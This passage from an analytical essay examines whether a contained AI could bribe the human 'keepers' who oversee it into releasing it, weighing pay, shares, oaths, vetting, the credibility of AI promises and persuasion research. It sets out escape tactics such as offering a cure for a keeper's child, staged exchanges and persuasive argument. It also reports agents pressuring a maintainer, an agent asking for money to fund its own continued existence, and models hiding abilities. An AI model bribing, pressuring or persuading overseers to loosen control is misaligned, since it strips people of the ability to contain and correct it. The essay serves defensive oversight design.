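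Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues review other cases with mixed results. Indian customs officers took bribes at the same rate after a pay reform in 1997, while Georgia's police became less corrupt after large pay rises that were part of a wider reform. Pay cuts may increase corruption more than pay rises reduce it. When Romania unexpectedly cut pay in public schools by 25%, their exam pass rates rose relative to those of private schools, apparently because public school teachers had become more corrupt.

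Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues compared countries and found that higher public-sector pay may reduce corruption where pay is fairly equal, but can increase it where the best-paid officials earn far more than the worst-paid. Their measures of corruption rely on people's perceptions, so the finding is uncertain. It should still worry AI companies, where a person who approves network requests may work near researchers earning many times as much. A pay rise might do little for her loyalty if it reminded her of the difference.

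High pay could also attract the wrong applicants. Olken describes an experiment by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi in which a rural works programme in Mexico offered either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month, depending on where people had seen the advertisement. Applicants offered the higher wage scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service, but were less likely to have done charity work in the past year. The results give no strong reason to fear that good pay drives away public-spirited people, although $500 a month is far below an AI researcher's salary.

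### Pay at AI companies and government institutes

AI companies already pay some keepers a very large premium. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Employees also receive salaries, and leading American laboratories commonly advertise research jobs at $300,000 or more.

Government evaluators earn much less. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs paying £65,000 to £145,000. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and a government can't offer its staff shares.

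The next table puts these figures into the formula for an OpenAI employee with average shares and for an evaluator in the middle of the British range. It assumes five more years at the same pay and a 90% chance of detection. Pay after dismissal is a guess.

| | OpenAI employee | British evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay per year** | $1.8 million | £105,000 |
| **Pay per year after dismissal** | $200,000 | £65,000 |
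| **Premium over five years** | $8 million | £200,000 |
| **Largest bribe deterred if lost on detection** | $72 million | £1.8 million |
| **Largest irrevocable benefit deterred** | $7.2 million | £180,000 |

The OpenAI employee has a strong financial reason to turn down almost any sum a human criminal would offer. An irrevocable benefit only has to be a tenth as large to tempt her. The evaluator's pay gives him a reason to refuse an ordinary bribe, but almost none to refuse a cure for someone he loves.

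Both columns may be too optimistic. Some enormous awards raise the average for OpenAI, and many of the staff and contractors who handle access probably receive less. Shares that an employee already owns outright don't count towards the premium, because she would keep them if she were dismissed.

The evaluator may have no premium. Many people with his skills could earn more at an AI company, so after an ordinary dismissal *v* would exceed *w*, and by the formula his pay would not deter him. He would lose money only if other employers learned why he had been dismissed. An institute that dismissed a corrupt evaluator quietly to avoid embarrassment would therefore weaken the deterrent for the others. The pay gap also implies that most evaluators have some reason other than money for doing the work, and that reason may protect them better than a moderate pay rise would.

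### Shares and the company's success

Shares give a keeper a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. They also give her a reason to want the company's next model on sale quickly, and these two interests can conflict.

Suppose an evaluator inside a company finds signs that a model is hiding its abilities. Reporting them could delay the launch by months and reduce the value of her shares. If she leaves them out of her report and the model then gets wider access than the company's rules allow, the AI has been released without offering her anything. A contained AI that made the company richer could benefit from her silence without discussing it with her.

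Shares also fail to reflect the full size of large harms. If a release did $100 billion of damage to other people, a keeper with $3 million in shares could lose at most $3 million. Her potential gain from a successful launch has no such limit. A keeper who cared only about her shares would therefore accept risks that the public would not.

An employer can also use shares to keep people quiet about its own behaviour. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise it. OpenAI then said it had never done this and removed the provision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that year, had refused to sign even though he believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Decades earlier, Dickens and colleagues had described the general problem that an employer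 who can take away a worker's money can demand things that have nothing to do with honesty.

Deferred cash would reward keepers for safety more directly than shares do. A company could set aside a fixed sum each year, regardless of its share price, and pay it several years later unless an investigation found that the keeper had broken the access rules or hidden a problem. Someone outside the company would have to run the investigation, because otherwise managers could threaten to withhold the money from a keeper who reported something inconvenient to a regulator.

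### Paying only for likely bribes

An employer might object that nobody sets a salary to withstand a billion-dollar bribe. Banks don't pay cashiers enough to make theft unthinkable, and most of the recent American spies Herbig studied received no money. On this view, pay only needs to deter keepers from taking the bribes they are likely to be offered.

Employers normally behave this way. Dickens and colleagues report that American firms could have saved up to $3 billion a year by claiming the airline rewards their staff collected on business trips. Most had given up because the effort cost more than it saved. A company that stopped every small theft would waste money and probably make its staff miserable.

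The objection is largely right about money bribes. A salary premium of a few hundred thousand dollars, with good monitoring, is enough to make most believable offers of money a bad bargain. A contained AI would struggle to deliver even $1 million without someone noticing.

The argument is weaker where one corrupt or careless employee can do enormous damage. Dickens and colleagues also describe the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant, where management could not stop staff from sleeping in the control room. The staff gained only some rest, but the plant paid a $1.35 million fine and faced more than 20 months of closure, while its owners spent about $14 million a month on replacement power. An employer has to consider the possible harm as well as the temptation, since a small temptation can lead to great harm.

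"Likely" also means something different when the briber can choose what to offer. A human criminal usually has a limited budget and wants to make a profit. An AI can promise anything without spending money, and if it knows a keeper well, it can offer the cure she needs instead of money she would refuse. She is then most likely to be offered the rare benefit that her pay can't match, if the AI can make her believe in it.

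Paying enough to deter such offers would be wasteful as well as unreliable. With fifty keepers and a 90% chance of detection, it would cost about $56 million in premiums to deter them from accepting an irrevocable benefit worth $1 million. Setting the premium high enough to deter a parent who values a cure at $20 million would raise the total to $1.1 billion, nearly all of it paid to people whose families were healthy. The employer would do better to pay every keeper a moderate premium and spend some of the savings on medical help and paid reassignment for the few who need them.

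## Oaths, conscience and vetting

A salary deters a keeper only as far as she expects her employer to catch her, but guilt troubles her whether or not anybody finds out. If *G* is the amount she would pay to avoid the guilt of breaking her word, the condition for refusing an irrevocable benefit becomes

*p*(*w* − *v* + *F*) + *G* ≥ *b*.

A low chance of detection makes pay and prison weaker deterrents, but it doesn't weaken guilt (*G*). If the chance is 50%, guilt that a keeper would pay $100,000 to avoid deters her as much as $200,000 of extra pay. Guilt also deters her even if the release would ruin her employer, because nobody has to impose it. An oath is an attempt to raise *G* by asking for a signature, which would be a very cheap defence if it worked.

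### How an oath binds

An oath can work through a keeper's self-image. Once she has sworn not to do something, she can't easily do it and still think of herself as someone who keeps her word. This works only if she cares about keeping her word and recognises what she is doing as a breach.

An oath can also carry a legal penalty, as it does for a witness who lies in court. The penalty is then part of *F*, so it depends on somebody detecting the breach, proving it and still being able to punish it. The oath often adds nothing to the penalty, because the law applies anyway. British officials sign a declaration about the Official Secrets Act, but the Act binds them even if they refuse to sign.

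An oath can also make someone a member of a group. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Dutch Bankers' Oath, which since 2015 has required everyone in the Dutch financial sector to put the interests of clients and society above their own. A disciplinary body can fine or temporarily ban bank staff who break the rules. This kind of oath needs a group whose respect the keeper wants, and whose members would hear of a breach and condemn it. Keepers don't yet have a profession of their own. A close group may also protect a member who has done wrong.

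### Honesty oaths in experiments

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test. Its 21,506 participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, earned money from a task and then declared their income for tax. Some swore one of 21 oaths, which 44 researchers had helped to propose and select, and others swore nothing. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven made no clear difference.

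*Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025), a summary for the British Psychological Society, describes a task in which income was taxed at 35% and liars faced no penalty. With the most effective oath, 11.6% of the tax was lost, compared with 21% without an oath. That oath named the exact act of declaring the final income from the task. Oaths about being an honest person, guilt or trust in society generally failed. Employers who ask keepers to swear that they are people of integrity are therefore probably wasting time.

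Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) found in *Truth Telling Under Oath* that how a choice is described also matters. In their experiment, 240 people each reported four die rolls to a partner and could sometimes earn more by lying. The researchers invited half of them, before they knew what the experiment was about, to swear on their honour to tell the truth, and almost all of those invited signed the oath.

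| How the instructions described a false message | Lies without the oath | Lies with the oath |
|---|---|---|
| In neutral terms | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| As a lie | 25.4% | 17.1% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance. When the instructions labelled false statements as lies, the oath raised the share of people who never lied from 23% to 53%. It also cut the rate of lying from 35% to 16.7% when a lie gained the liar €1 and cost the partner €5. In a follow-up where each person made only one decision, the oath reduced lying whether or not the instructions used that label.

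In the neutral version, people who lied under oath took a median of 37 seconds, compared with 31 for liars who had sworn nothing. Jacquemet and colleagues think those under oath knew they were lying but felt the experiment allowed it. A keeper might feel the same about a form that calls unauthorised access an "exception", especially if her colleagues approve exceptions every day.

Oaths also seem to have little effect on the people most likely to be dishonest. In a tax experiment, an oath reduced the number of people who lied a little but not the number of chronic liars (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020, *Who'll stop lying under oath?*). In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath cut dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than halved the selfish ones. An employer could expect an oath to prevent some careless favours, but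 it may not deter a keeper who is ready to take a bribe.

One popular version of the idea, having people sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom, has failed to replicate. Researchers reported in 2012 that it made people more honest, and governments adopted it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people, which found no effect. One of the six repeated an original experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. Five of the seven authors had also written the 2012 paper, which the journal later retracted after the blog Data Colada found evidence of fabrication in its insurance data.

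Kristal and colleagues tested the effect of where people sign, and explicitly make no claim about oaths in general. Their result still gives an employer a reason not to rely on small changes to paperwork.

### What small stakes leave unknown

Participants in the studies by Kristal and colleagues could gain at most about $50. Those in the French die experiment took home €11.70 on average, including €5 for turning up. No lie seriously harmed anyone, and each experiment was over quickly.

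These results are compatible with two views of *G*. An oath might add a fixed amount of guilt, worth perhaps $5, which would deter many people from telling a $10 lie but make no difference to a $10 million bribe. Or the guilt might grow with the size of the wrong, and then an oath could still matter when a keeper is deciding whether to endanger a city. The lost-wallet experiment supports the second view, but only for sums up to $94. No experiment on oaths has used stakes large enough to tell which view is right.

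Field studies, which involve real taxes and real jobs, have found mixed support or none for the idea, according to the 2023 paper by Zickfeld and colleagues.

### A promise to the employer and a duty to a child

A keeper whose son is dying has a duty to him that predates any oath, and she probably feels it more strongly. A 2023 paper comes closest to testing such a conflict. It reports seven studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico, who could win more by lying about a die roll or about which shape they had picked in their heads. Swearing an oath reduced the odds of their reporting a better result by about 21%, a small effect equal to about an eighth of a standard deviation.

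Other participants swore the oath but also had a partner who shared the winnings. For them the oath's effect shrank to about 5%, which could be chance. Having a partner did not by itself make people clearly more dishonest, so it mainly seems to have weakened the oath. The partners were strangers who had chatted online with participants for a few minutes at most. The chance to cure a sick child would presumably weaken an oath much more.

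Some people have put a public duty before their family. In 1999 Michael Aris, the husband of the Burmese opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi, was dying of cancer in England. Burma's military government refused him a visa and encouraged her to go to him instead. She believed it would never let her return, so she stayed, and he died without seeing her again. Before they married, she had asked him to help her do her duty if her people ever needed her.

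She gave up a last meeting, not a cure, so her temptation was weaker than the keeper's would be. But her family had known about the duty and accepted it long before it required any sacrifice from them. A keeper whose husband has never heard what she guards, or why, would have to explain her refusal to him at the worst moment.

An oath can also reduce the conflict by giving the keeper a way out. If she has promised to tell her employer about a serious illness in the family and to step aside, she can keep that promise without harming her son, and she no longer has to choose between her oath and her son every time she logs in.

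### When breaking the oath looks like keeping it

A keeper who has sworn to protect humanity may come to believe that humanity needs the AI to be free. Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013, argued that he had kept his oath because it was to defend the Constitution, not to keep secrets. Whether or not he was right, the oath's broad wording left him to decide what it required. A keeper who was offered a cure would also have a strong motive to decide in the AI's favour.

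A person can also believe that the public is in danger and act on that belief without betraying anyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I left before any of my equity vested", he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and staff receive no shares until they have stayed for six. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* points out that most people who raise an alarm about their employer secure their money first.

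Nobody had offered Coxon a bribe, and the reports don't give the value his shares would have had. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so the loss may have hurt him less than it would hurt somebody with no savings. Daniel Kokotajlo had been ready to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Both men still put their convictions ahead of money, which is some evidence that conscience can lead a keeper to refuse a large financial reward, but weaker evidence that it can lead a keeper to refuse an offer to save a child's life.

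People who follow their consciences don't all do the same thing, however. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon had resigned, while Hubinger still held his post. An employer that hires keepers for their principles has to expect some of them to leave or to criticise it in public. If it punishes them for that, it takes away the honest options for a keeper who thinks the rules are wrong.

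A keeper's oath should cover specific acts and allow no exceptions based on her own view of what is good for humanity. She could promise never to widen an AI's access without approval, even if she is certain the result would be good, and to take her reasons to a named person instead.

### Time and much larger stakes

Most keepers would swear an oath when they started the job and might receive a bribe offer years later. The experiments can't show whether the oath would still affect them by then, since most participants swore theirs minutes before they had a chance to lie. In the large tax experiment, oaths worked slightly better if people swore them just before declaring their income, which suggests that even a short delay may weaken an oath's effect.

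Commitments can last for decades in some circumstances. In 1985 the South African president, P. W. Botha, offered to free Nelson Mandela if he renounced violence as a political weapon. Mandela, who had been in prison for more than 22 years, refused. But he had fellow prisoners and a worldwide movement to remind him of what he stood for. A keeper who swore an oath at her induction and never heard of it again would have no such reminders.

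She could repeat the oath when she approves a request, though it makes sense to save it for the few decisions that would give the AI much more freedom. In the tax experiment, typing out the best oath worked better than ticking a box, perhaps because people had to think about the words. With twenty approvals a day, typing it each time would probably become as automatic as ticking.

Prisoners of war are more useful than experiments as evidence about very large stakes. In 1968 the North Vietnamese offered to send home John McCain, a badly injured American pilot whose father was a senior admiral. The American military's Code of Conduct forbids prisoners to accept special favours from the enemy, and the prisoners took this to mean that the men captured first should leave first. McCain refused. His captors tortured him, and he remained in prison until 1973.

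This case is quite close to the bribery argument, because his captors were offering him something nobody else could provide. The code specified exactly what he must not accept, and the other prisoners would have known if he had accepted it. A keeper who turns down an AI's offer in private has no comrades watching, and nobody will admire her refusal unless she reports the offer.

About a dozen American prisoners went home early from North Vietnam, at least one of them on a superior's orders. People remember famous refusals but seldom hear about those who quietly gave in. The refusals can therefore show that a commitment may hold despite enormous hardship, but not how often it does, which an employer with many keepers needs to know.

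### What vetting can and cannot find

An employer can try to hire people who are harder to tempt, instead of strengthening a keeper's conscience. The US guidelines for granting security clearances, in force since June 2017, list thirteen areas of concern, including allegiance, foreign ties, criminal conduct, drugs, alcohol, the handling of protected information, and money. In several of these areas, officials are partly checking whether somebody could pressure the applicant.

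Debt is among the easiest of these to check because it appears in credit files and court records and usually builds up slowly. The applicant can often pay it off. The guidelines treat people who owe more than they can manage as at greater risk of breaking the law for money. Officials also look for wealth that a person's salary can't explain, but this can work badly in practice. Aldrich Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house years before his arrest, and he passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

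The guidelines treat a relative's illness differently, mentioning medical emergencies mainly as an excuse for debt. An applicant whose debts come from one, and who has handled them responsibly, may still get a clearance. The guidelines recognise that people can be vulnerable through those they love, but chiefly when a relative has ties to a foreign country. An official following the guidelines would have little reason to worry about a loyal, solvent engineer whose daughter has a rare cancer.

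The official could not have predicted it either. If 2% of keepers each year learn that somebody close to them is dying, about 18% of the people an employer hires will face this within ten years, even if it rejects every applicant who is already in that position. American agencies have been replacing the checks they ran every five or ten years with continuous ones, which can reveal a new debt quickly. Continuous checks would not usually reveal a diagnosis, and most people would object if they did.

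Excluding people with sick relatives would also be unfair, since they have done nothing wrong and may especially need the salary and health insurance. It may well be illegal. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to reject an applicant because of a relative's disability, and many serious illnesses count as disabilities. The policy would also give staff a reason to hide a relative's illness.

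Testing applicants for honesty is not very informative. In the 2023 studies by Zickfeld and colleagues, people who described themselves as more honest and modest on a questionnaire reported lower winnings, but the correlation was only −0.11. Differences in questionnaire scores accounted for about 1% of the differences in reported winnings. Luck also affected the winnings, so the real link with honesty is probably stronger. But applicants for a well-paid job have a strong reason to exaggerate their virtues, which these participants did not.

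Vetting helps against money bribes and against people with a record of breaking rules, but it offers little protection from a bribe that appeals to a decent person in a crisis.

### Codes for people who oversee AI

There appears to be no oath or professional code written specifically for people who guard contained AIs. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted a version of the doctors' Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI, not keepers in particular. Professional bodies also have general codes. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* discusses the British Computer Society's code of conduct and efforts by two American associations to develop ethical principles. A keeper who gave access in exchange for a cure would break the spirit of any of these, though they don't describe her situation.

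The closest research on overseers is about training. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports three pilot studies of exercises meant to prepare people for the moral side of supervising AI. It notes that the European Union's AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary skills, training and authority, and that people disagree about what this means in practice. Such exercises could let keepers think through an offer of a cure before they are frightened and short of time. Nobody has tested whether that would change how they respond to one.

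An employer could use the evidence on wording to write an oath. A keeper might swear not to widen the AI's access, approve its actions or leave anything out of a report in return for a benefit to herself or anyone she loves. She might also promise to report any offer the same day, and to say so if illness or debt at home makes the job harder. The first promise states the breach explicitly, so she can't mistake it for an exception to the oath. She can act on the others at once, while she is still unsure whether she would refuse an offer.

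## Whether the keeper would believe the offer

An offer tempts a keeper only as far as she expects the AI to deliver. A human briber can hand over cash, but a contained AI can often only make promises, and the keeper's job exists because nobody fully trusts the AI.

### Who goes first

Suppose an AI has a cure for a keeper's sick son and wants a network connection in return. If the AI hands over the cure first, the keeper can take it and leave the connection closed. She also takes a risk if she goes first, because the AI could then withhold the cure. No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, and to complain to her employer she would have to admit opening the connection.

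Human criminals also risk being cheated by the people they deal with, and they manage that risk partly through violence and the prospect of doing more business together. A contained AI can't hurt a keeper who cheats it. The AI could tell her employer that she had taken the cure, but she could report everything first and say truthfully that she had given nothing in return.

The keeper has to release the AI before she gets the cure if making it needs laboratories that the contained AI cannot reach. If the AI can hand the cure over while still contained, it can go first, but it then has to rely on her gratitude or her promise to release it.

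The keeper and the AI could also divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither risks much at a time. This works only while both expect another step. At the last step, whoever has already received everything has no selfish reason to give anything back, and the other side may stop earlier if it foresees this. Releasing an AI makes the problem worse because the steps are unequal. A single permission may give the AI enough freedom that it no longer needs the keeper, and she may not know in advance which one.

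### Why a selfish AI might pay

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks when an AI that is far stronger than people and indifferent to their welfare would trade with them instead of robbing them. In his example, the AI wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc.

If the AI is too strong to punish and people can't escape it, the outcome depends on its patience. Suppose it can seize 100 units of zinc now, after which people lose heart and it gets only 10 in each later period. Alternatively, it can take 40 in every period and leave people enough to make production worthwhile. If δ is the value it places on a unit next period relative to a unit now, it prefers the moderate tax when

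δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

which means that δ has to be at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

His last case is the closest to bribery. The AI has only one chance to take anything, and people respond by making just enough zinc for themselves. That leaves no extra zinc to steal, so if the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to make more.

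A well-contained AI can't take a keeper's cooperation, just as no AI can take zinc that nobody has made yet, so it has a reason to pay first. But in Thompson's model, the AI can seize what little people have if they accept the advance and make nothing. A contained AI can't do this to a keeper who takes the bribe and doesn't cooperate.

The model gives a keeper who acts first little reason to trust the offer. The people in the model can keep making zinc, but she has already given the AI the one thing it wanted from her. A purely selfish AI would then keep its promise only if it still needed her, wanted the trust of others who might hear about her, or feared punishment.

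However, keeping the promise might take a powerful AI almost no effort. If it could cure her son with a few minutes' work, even a weak reason to do so might be enough, such as a habit of honesty left over from training. She could therefore think the AI is selfish and still believe there is a fair chance it would keep its promise. Thompson's paper is purely theoretical and treats humanity mostly as a single party, so she can't use it to estimate that chance.

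### What a record of kept promises proves

The AI has to be able and willing to deliver. If a keeper thinks there is a 50% chance that it can cure her son, and a 10% chance that it would if it could, her delivery credence *d* is 5%. A correct diagnosis that several doctors had missed might convince her that it is able, but would raise *d* only to 10%.

Kept promises are evidence that an AI is willing to keep its word, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dishonest AI would have been to keep them too. Suppose the keeper initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is honest, meaning that it would keep every promise, even after its release. The AI then keeps five small promises. If *r* is the chance that a dishonest AI would have kept each of them, the five kept promises multiply the odds that the AI is honest by 1/*r*<sup>5</sup>.

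If *r* is 50%, her credence rises from 10% to 78%. If she thinks a dishonest AI would keep 95% of its small promises to win her trust, it rises only to about 13%. The higher figure for *r* seems more realistic for a capable AI whose keepers can retrain it or switch it off. Its good behaviour under supervision is therefore weak evidence of what it would do once free.

A keeper may not reason this way. After months of accurate help with her work, she may just feel that the AI is reliable. Her employer could warn her that an AI can be accurate about software and still lie about what it would do if she released it.

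An employer might also strengthen this trust by bargaining with the AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer AIs money or computing power in return for honest work or for admitting misbehaviour. *Making deals with AIs* reports a small trial that offered models a prize pool of $100 for revealing their own misalignment. In these deals the AI has to decide whether to trust people, but if they became routine, keepers would see the AI keep its bargains and might expect it to keep a private one. But an AI that could get what it wanted openly would have less reason to approach a keeper in secret.

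### How much belief is enough

Rearranging the earlier condition, *d* × *B* > *L*, gives the lowest credence at which a keeper would accept:

*d* > *L*/*B*.

If her son's cure is worth 100 times what the keeper expects to lose, she has enough reason to accept the offer if she thinks it has just over a 1% chance of being genuine. She could accept while believing that the AI is almost certainly lying.

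An employer therefore gains little by teaching keepers that the AI usually lies if they still see a 2% chance that its offer is real. Nobody can judge such small probabilities accurately. A frightened parent who should put the chance at 0.5% could easily put it at 3%, which would change her decision in this example.

### A disaster that the cured child would share

The threshold so far leaves out the danger of releasing the AI. Let *h* be the amount by which the keeper thinks her act would raise the chance of a disaster, and *C* what the disaster would cost her personally. She now accepts only when

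*d* × *B* − *h* × *C* > *L*.

Here *d* has to mean the chance that the AI keeps its promise and no disaster follows, because a cure is worth little to a child who dies in the disaster. Suppose that *B* is 100 times *L*, as before, and that *C* is 200 times *L*, because the disaster would kill the keeper, her husband and her other children.

| Added chance of disaster | Credence the keeper needs before accepting |
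|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 25% | 51% |
| 50% | No credence is high enough |

With these numbers, she should refuse once *h* exceeds 33%, even if she is certain that the AI would keep its promise. Even a selfish keeper who believes that the AI is dangerous has a reason to refuse besides pay or conscience, because she could be harmed too. Most bribes do not carry this risk. An official who sells a building permit, for example, seldom expects his own family to be hurt if the building collapses. A keeper who doubts the AI's promise also has more reason to fear it, since an AI that would cheat her is more likely to harm everybody.

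This reason doesn't apply to a keeper who thinks that talk of disaster is exaggerated. She sets *h* at zero and needs only the original 1%. Another keeper may believe in the danger in general but see none in the particular favour, such as leaving one entry out of a log. Even a real disaster may not count for much in *C* if it would happen far away or long after her death. The harm to the victims would then affect her decision only through her conscience, which is part of *L*.

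Despair can have the same effect by reducing *C*. Someone who is dying and has no family has little left to lose in a disaster. A father may feel that without his daughter he wouldn't care what happened to the world, though he might feel differently a year later.

Fatalism is a less obvious problem. If a keeper puts the chance of an AI disaster at 60% whatever she does, and thinks that releasing the AI would raise it to 61%, *h* is only 1%. She could be the most pessimistic keeper on the staff and still be easy to tempt. A warning like the one Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic might strengthen one keeper's resolve but convince another that it is too late for her choice to matter. Employers need keepers who think both that a release would be dangerous and that preventing one would make disaster less likely.

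The AI could promise to protect the keeper's family from whatever followed. If she believed this, *C* would fall, but she would be relying on the AI for her family's lives as well as for the cure.

### Promises too large to believe

The threshold seems to let an AI bribe anyone by promising enough. If a keeper thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would keep any promise it made, the AI only needs to promise something worth more than a million times what she would lose.

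Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal multiplies this by the tiny probability he assigns to the mugger keeping his word, and hands over the wallet.

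Few people would do the same, and there are several explanations of Pascal's mistake. He could trust a promise less the larger it is. If a keeper thinks a promise of $10,000 has a one in ten chance of being kept, and a promise of $10 billion has a one in ten million chance, both are worth $1,000 to her on average, and the AI gains nothing by exaggerating. There may also be a limit to how much anything can be worth to one person. And anyone known to pay muggers on these terms will soon meet more of them, which is a reason to refuse all such offers without calculating their expected value.

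These replies work well against an AI that promises a keeper a kingdom or a million years of life. A more modest promise, such as curing her child, is more dangerous because the replies are much weaker against it. Medicine cures children every day, so a sensible person could put the chance of a cure at 5%.

Some people fall for very large promises. In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a much larger one, which never arrives. A keeper who acts before being rewarded is in the same position. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 7,000 complaints of this fraud in 2024, with reported losses of roughly $100 million.

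People in positions of trust have also given away their employers' money in frauds of this kind. In the 1990s a director of the Brazilian bank Banco Noroeste sent about $190 million of the bank's money to swindlers who had promised him a $10 million commission on an airport that did not exist. In 2023 Shan Hanes, the chief executive of a small Kansas bank, sent $47.1 million of his bank's money to criminals running a fake cryptocurrency investment. The bank failed, and a court sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison. Both men worked in finance and should have been harder to fool than most people.

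The vast majority of people ignore fraudsters' emails, however. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that fraudsters tell absurd stories on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the fraudsters waste no time on anyone else. This strategy depends on writing to enormous numbers of strangers who seldom report the message. An AI with fifty keepers can't risk many refusals, since any keeper who refuses might report it. But a keeper has more reason to believe the AI than to believe a stranger's email, because she has seen what the AI can do.

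### What AI persuasion can do now

An AI could also make a keeper more confident that the offer is real by arguing well. The best evidence on how well current systems argue comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

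The final experiment tested whether people would also give up money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent years raising money for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

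The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. Participants were also very poor at noticing which persuaders told them more falsehoods.

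An employer could therefore make an AI less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages to keepers, a much milder restriction than the three-answer oracle that Armstrong considered. The limits would inconvenience keepers who have to read long reports, but most requests for access could fit in a paragraph.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Its effect on a new decision about donating was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A release may take only minutes, so this fading would help only if the employer required a delay between a request and its approval. The study doesn't show how much of the effect would disappear in a day or a week.

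These experiments also differ considerably from bribery. The participants were giving pennies to a charity that few people object to, and had no reason to be on their guard. The AI argued about policies and children in need, and did not have to convince anyone that it would keep a promise. The results make it plausible that an AI could give a keeper a long, convincing case for trusting it, but nobody has tested whether she would believe it.

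### Whether an AI has ever offered a bribe

As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI offering a bribe to a person who oversees it. This is weak evidence that no AI has done so, because a keeper who accepted a bribe would hide it, and a company might not disclose a refused offer.

The public catalogues of AI misbehaviour were not designed to find bribes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores them for overreach and deception, and its overview mentions no bribes, but it warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming in six months. Its list of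 behaviours includes power-seeking and strategic deception but not bribery, so it could have counted a bribe as something else.

AIs have put other kinds of pressure on people. The *Incident Report* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 describes a software maintainer who refused to approve malicious code despite pressure from an agent under test. According to Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*, an AI agent asked for money rather than offering it. It wrote to Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, asking him to help pay for its continued existence.

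AIs have also behaved corruptly towards each other in simulations. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave language models the roles of government institutions and had another model look for abuses of authority and improper exchanges of value. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role, such conduct appeared in 60% of runs under a federal system and in none under a system with more collective oversight. The agents dealt only with other AIs, so the simulation doesn't show whether they would try to bribe a human.

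## How many keepers have to accept

The last premise of the bribery argument is that one or a few willing people are enough to let the AI out, even if nearly every keeper refuses. How much this helps the AI depends on how the employer divides the power to release it and on what keepers do after they refuse a bribe.

### One keeper out of fifty

Let *q* now be the probability that a keeper would accept an offer from the AI. If *n* keepers can each release it alone, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one would accept is

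1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is 1%, this is about 39% for 50 keepers and 87% for 200, so even an employer that chooses its staff very well can have a serious problem.

Some keepers are easier to tempt than others, and for a given average chance of accepting, these differences make it more likely that somebody accepts. Suppose 49 of the 50 would never accept and the last would accept half the time. The average is still 1%, but the chance that somebody accepts rises from 39% to 50%. If keepers decide independently, 39% is the lowest possible chance for 50 people with that average.

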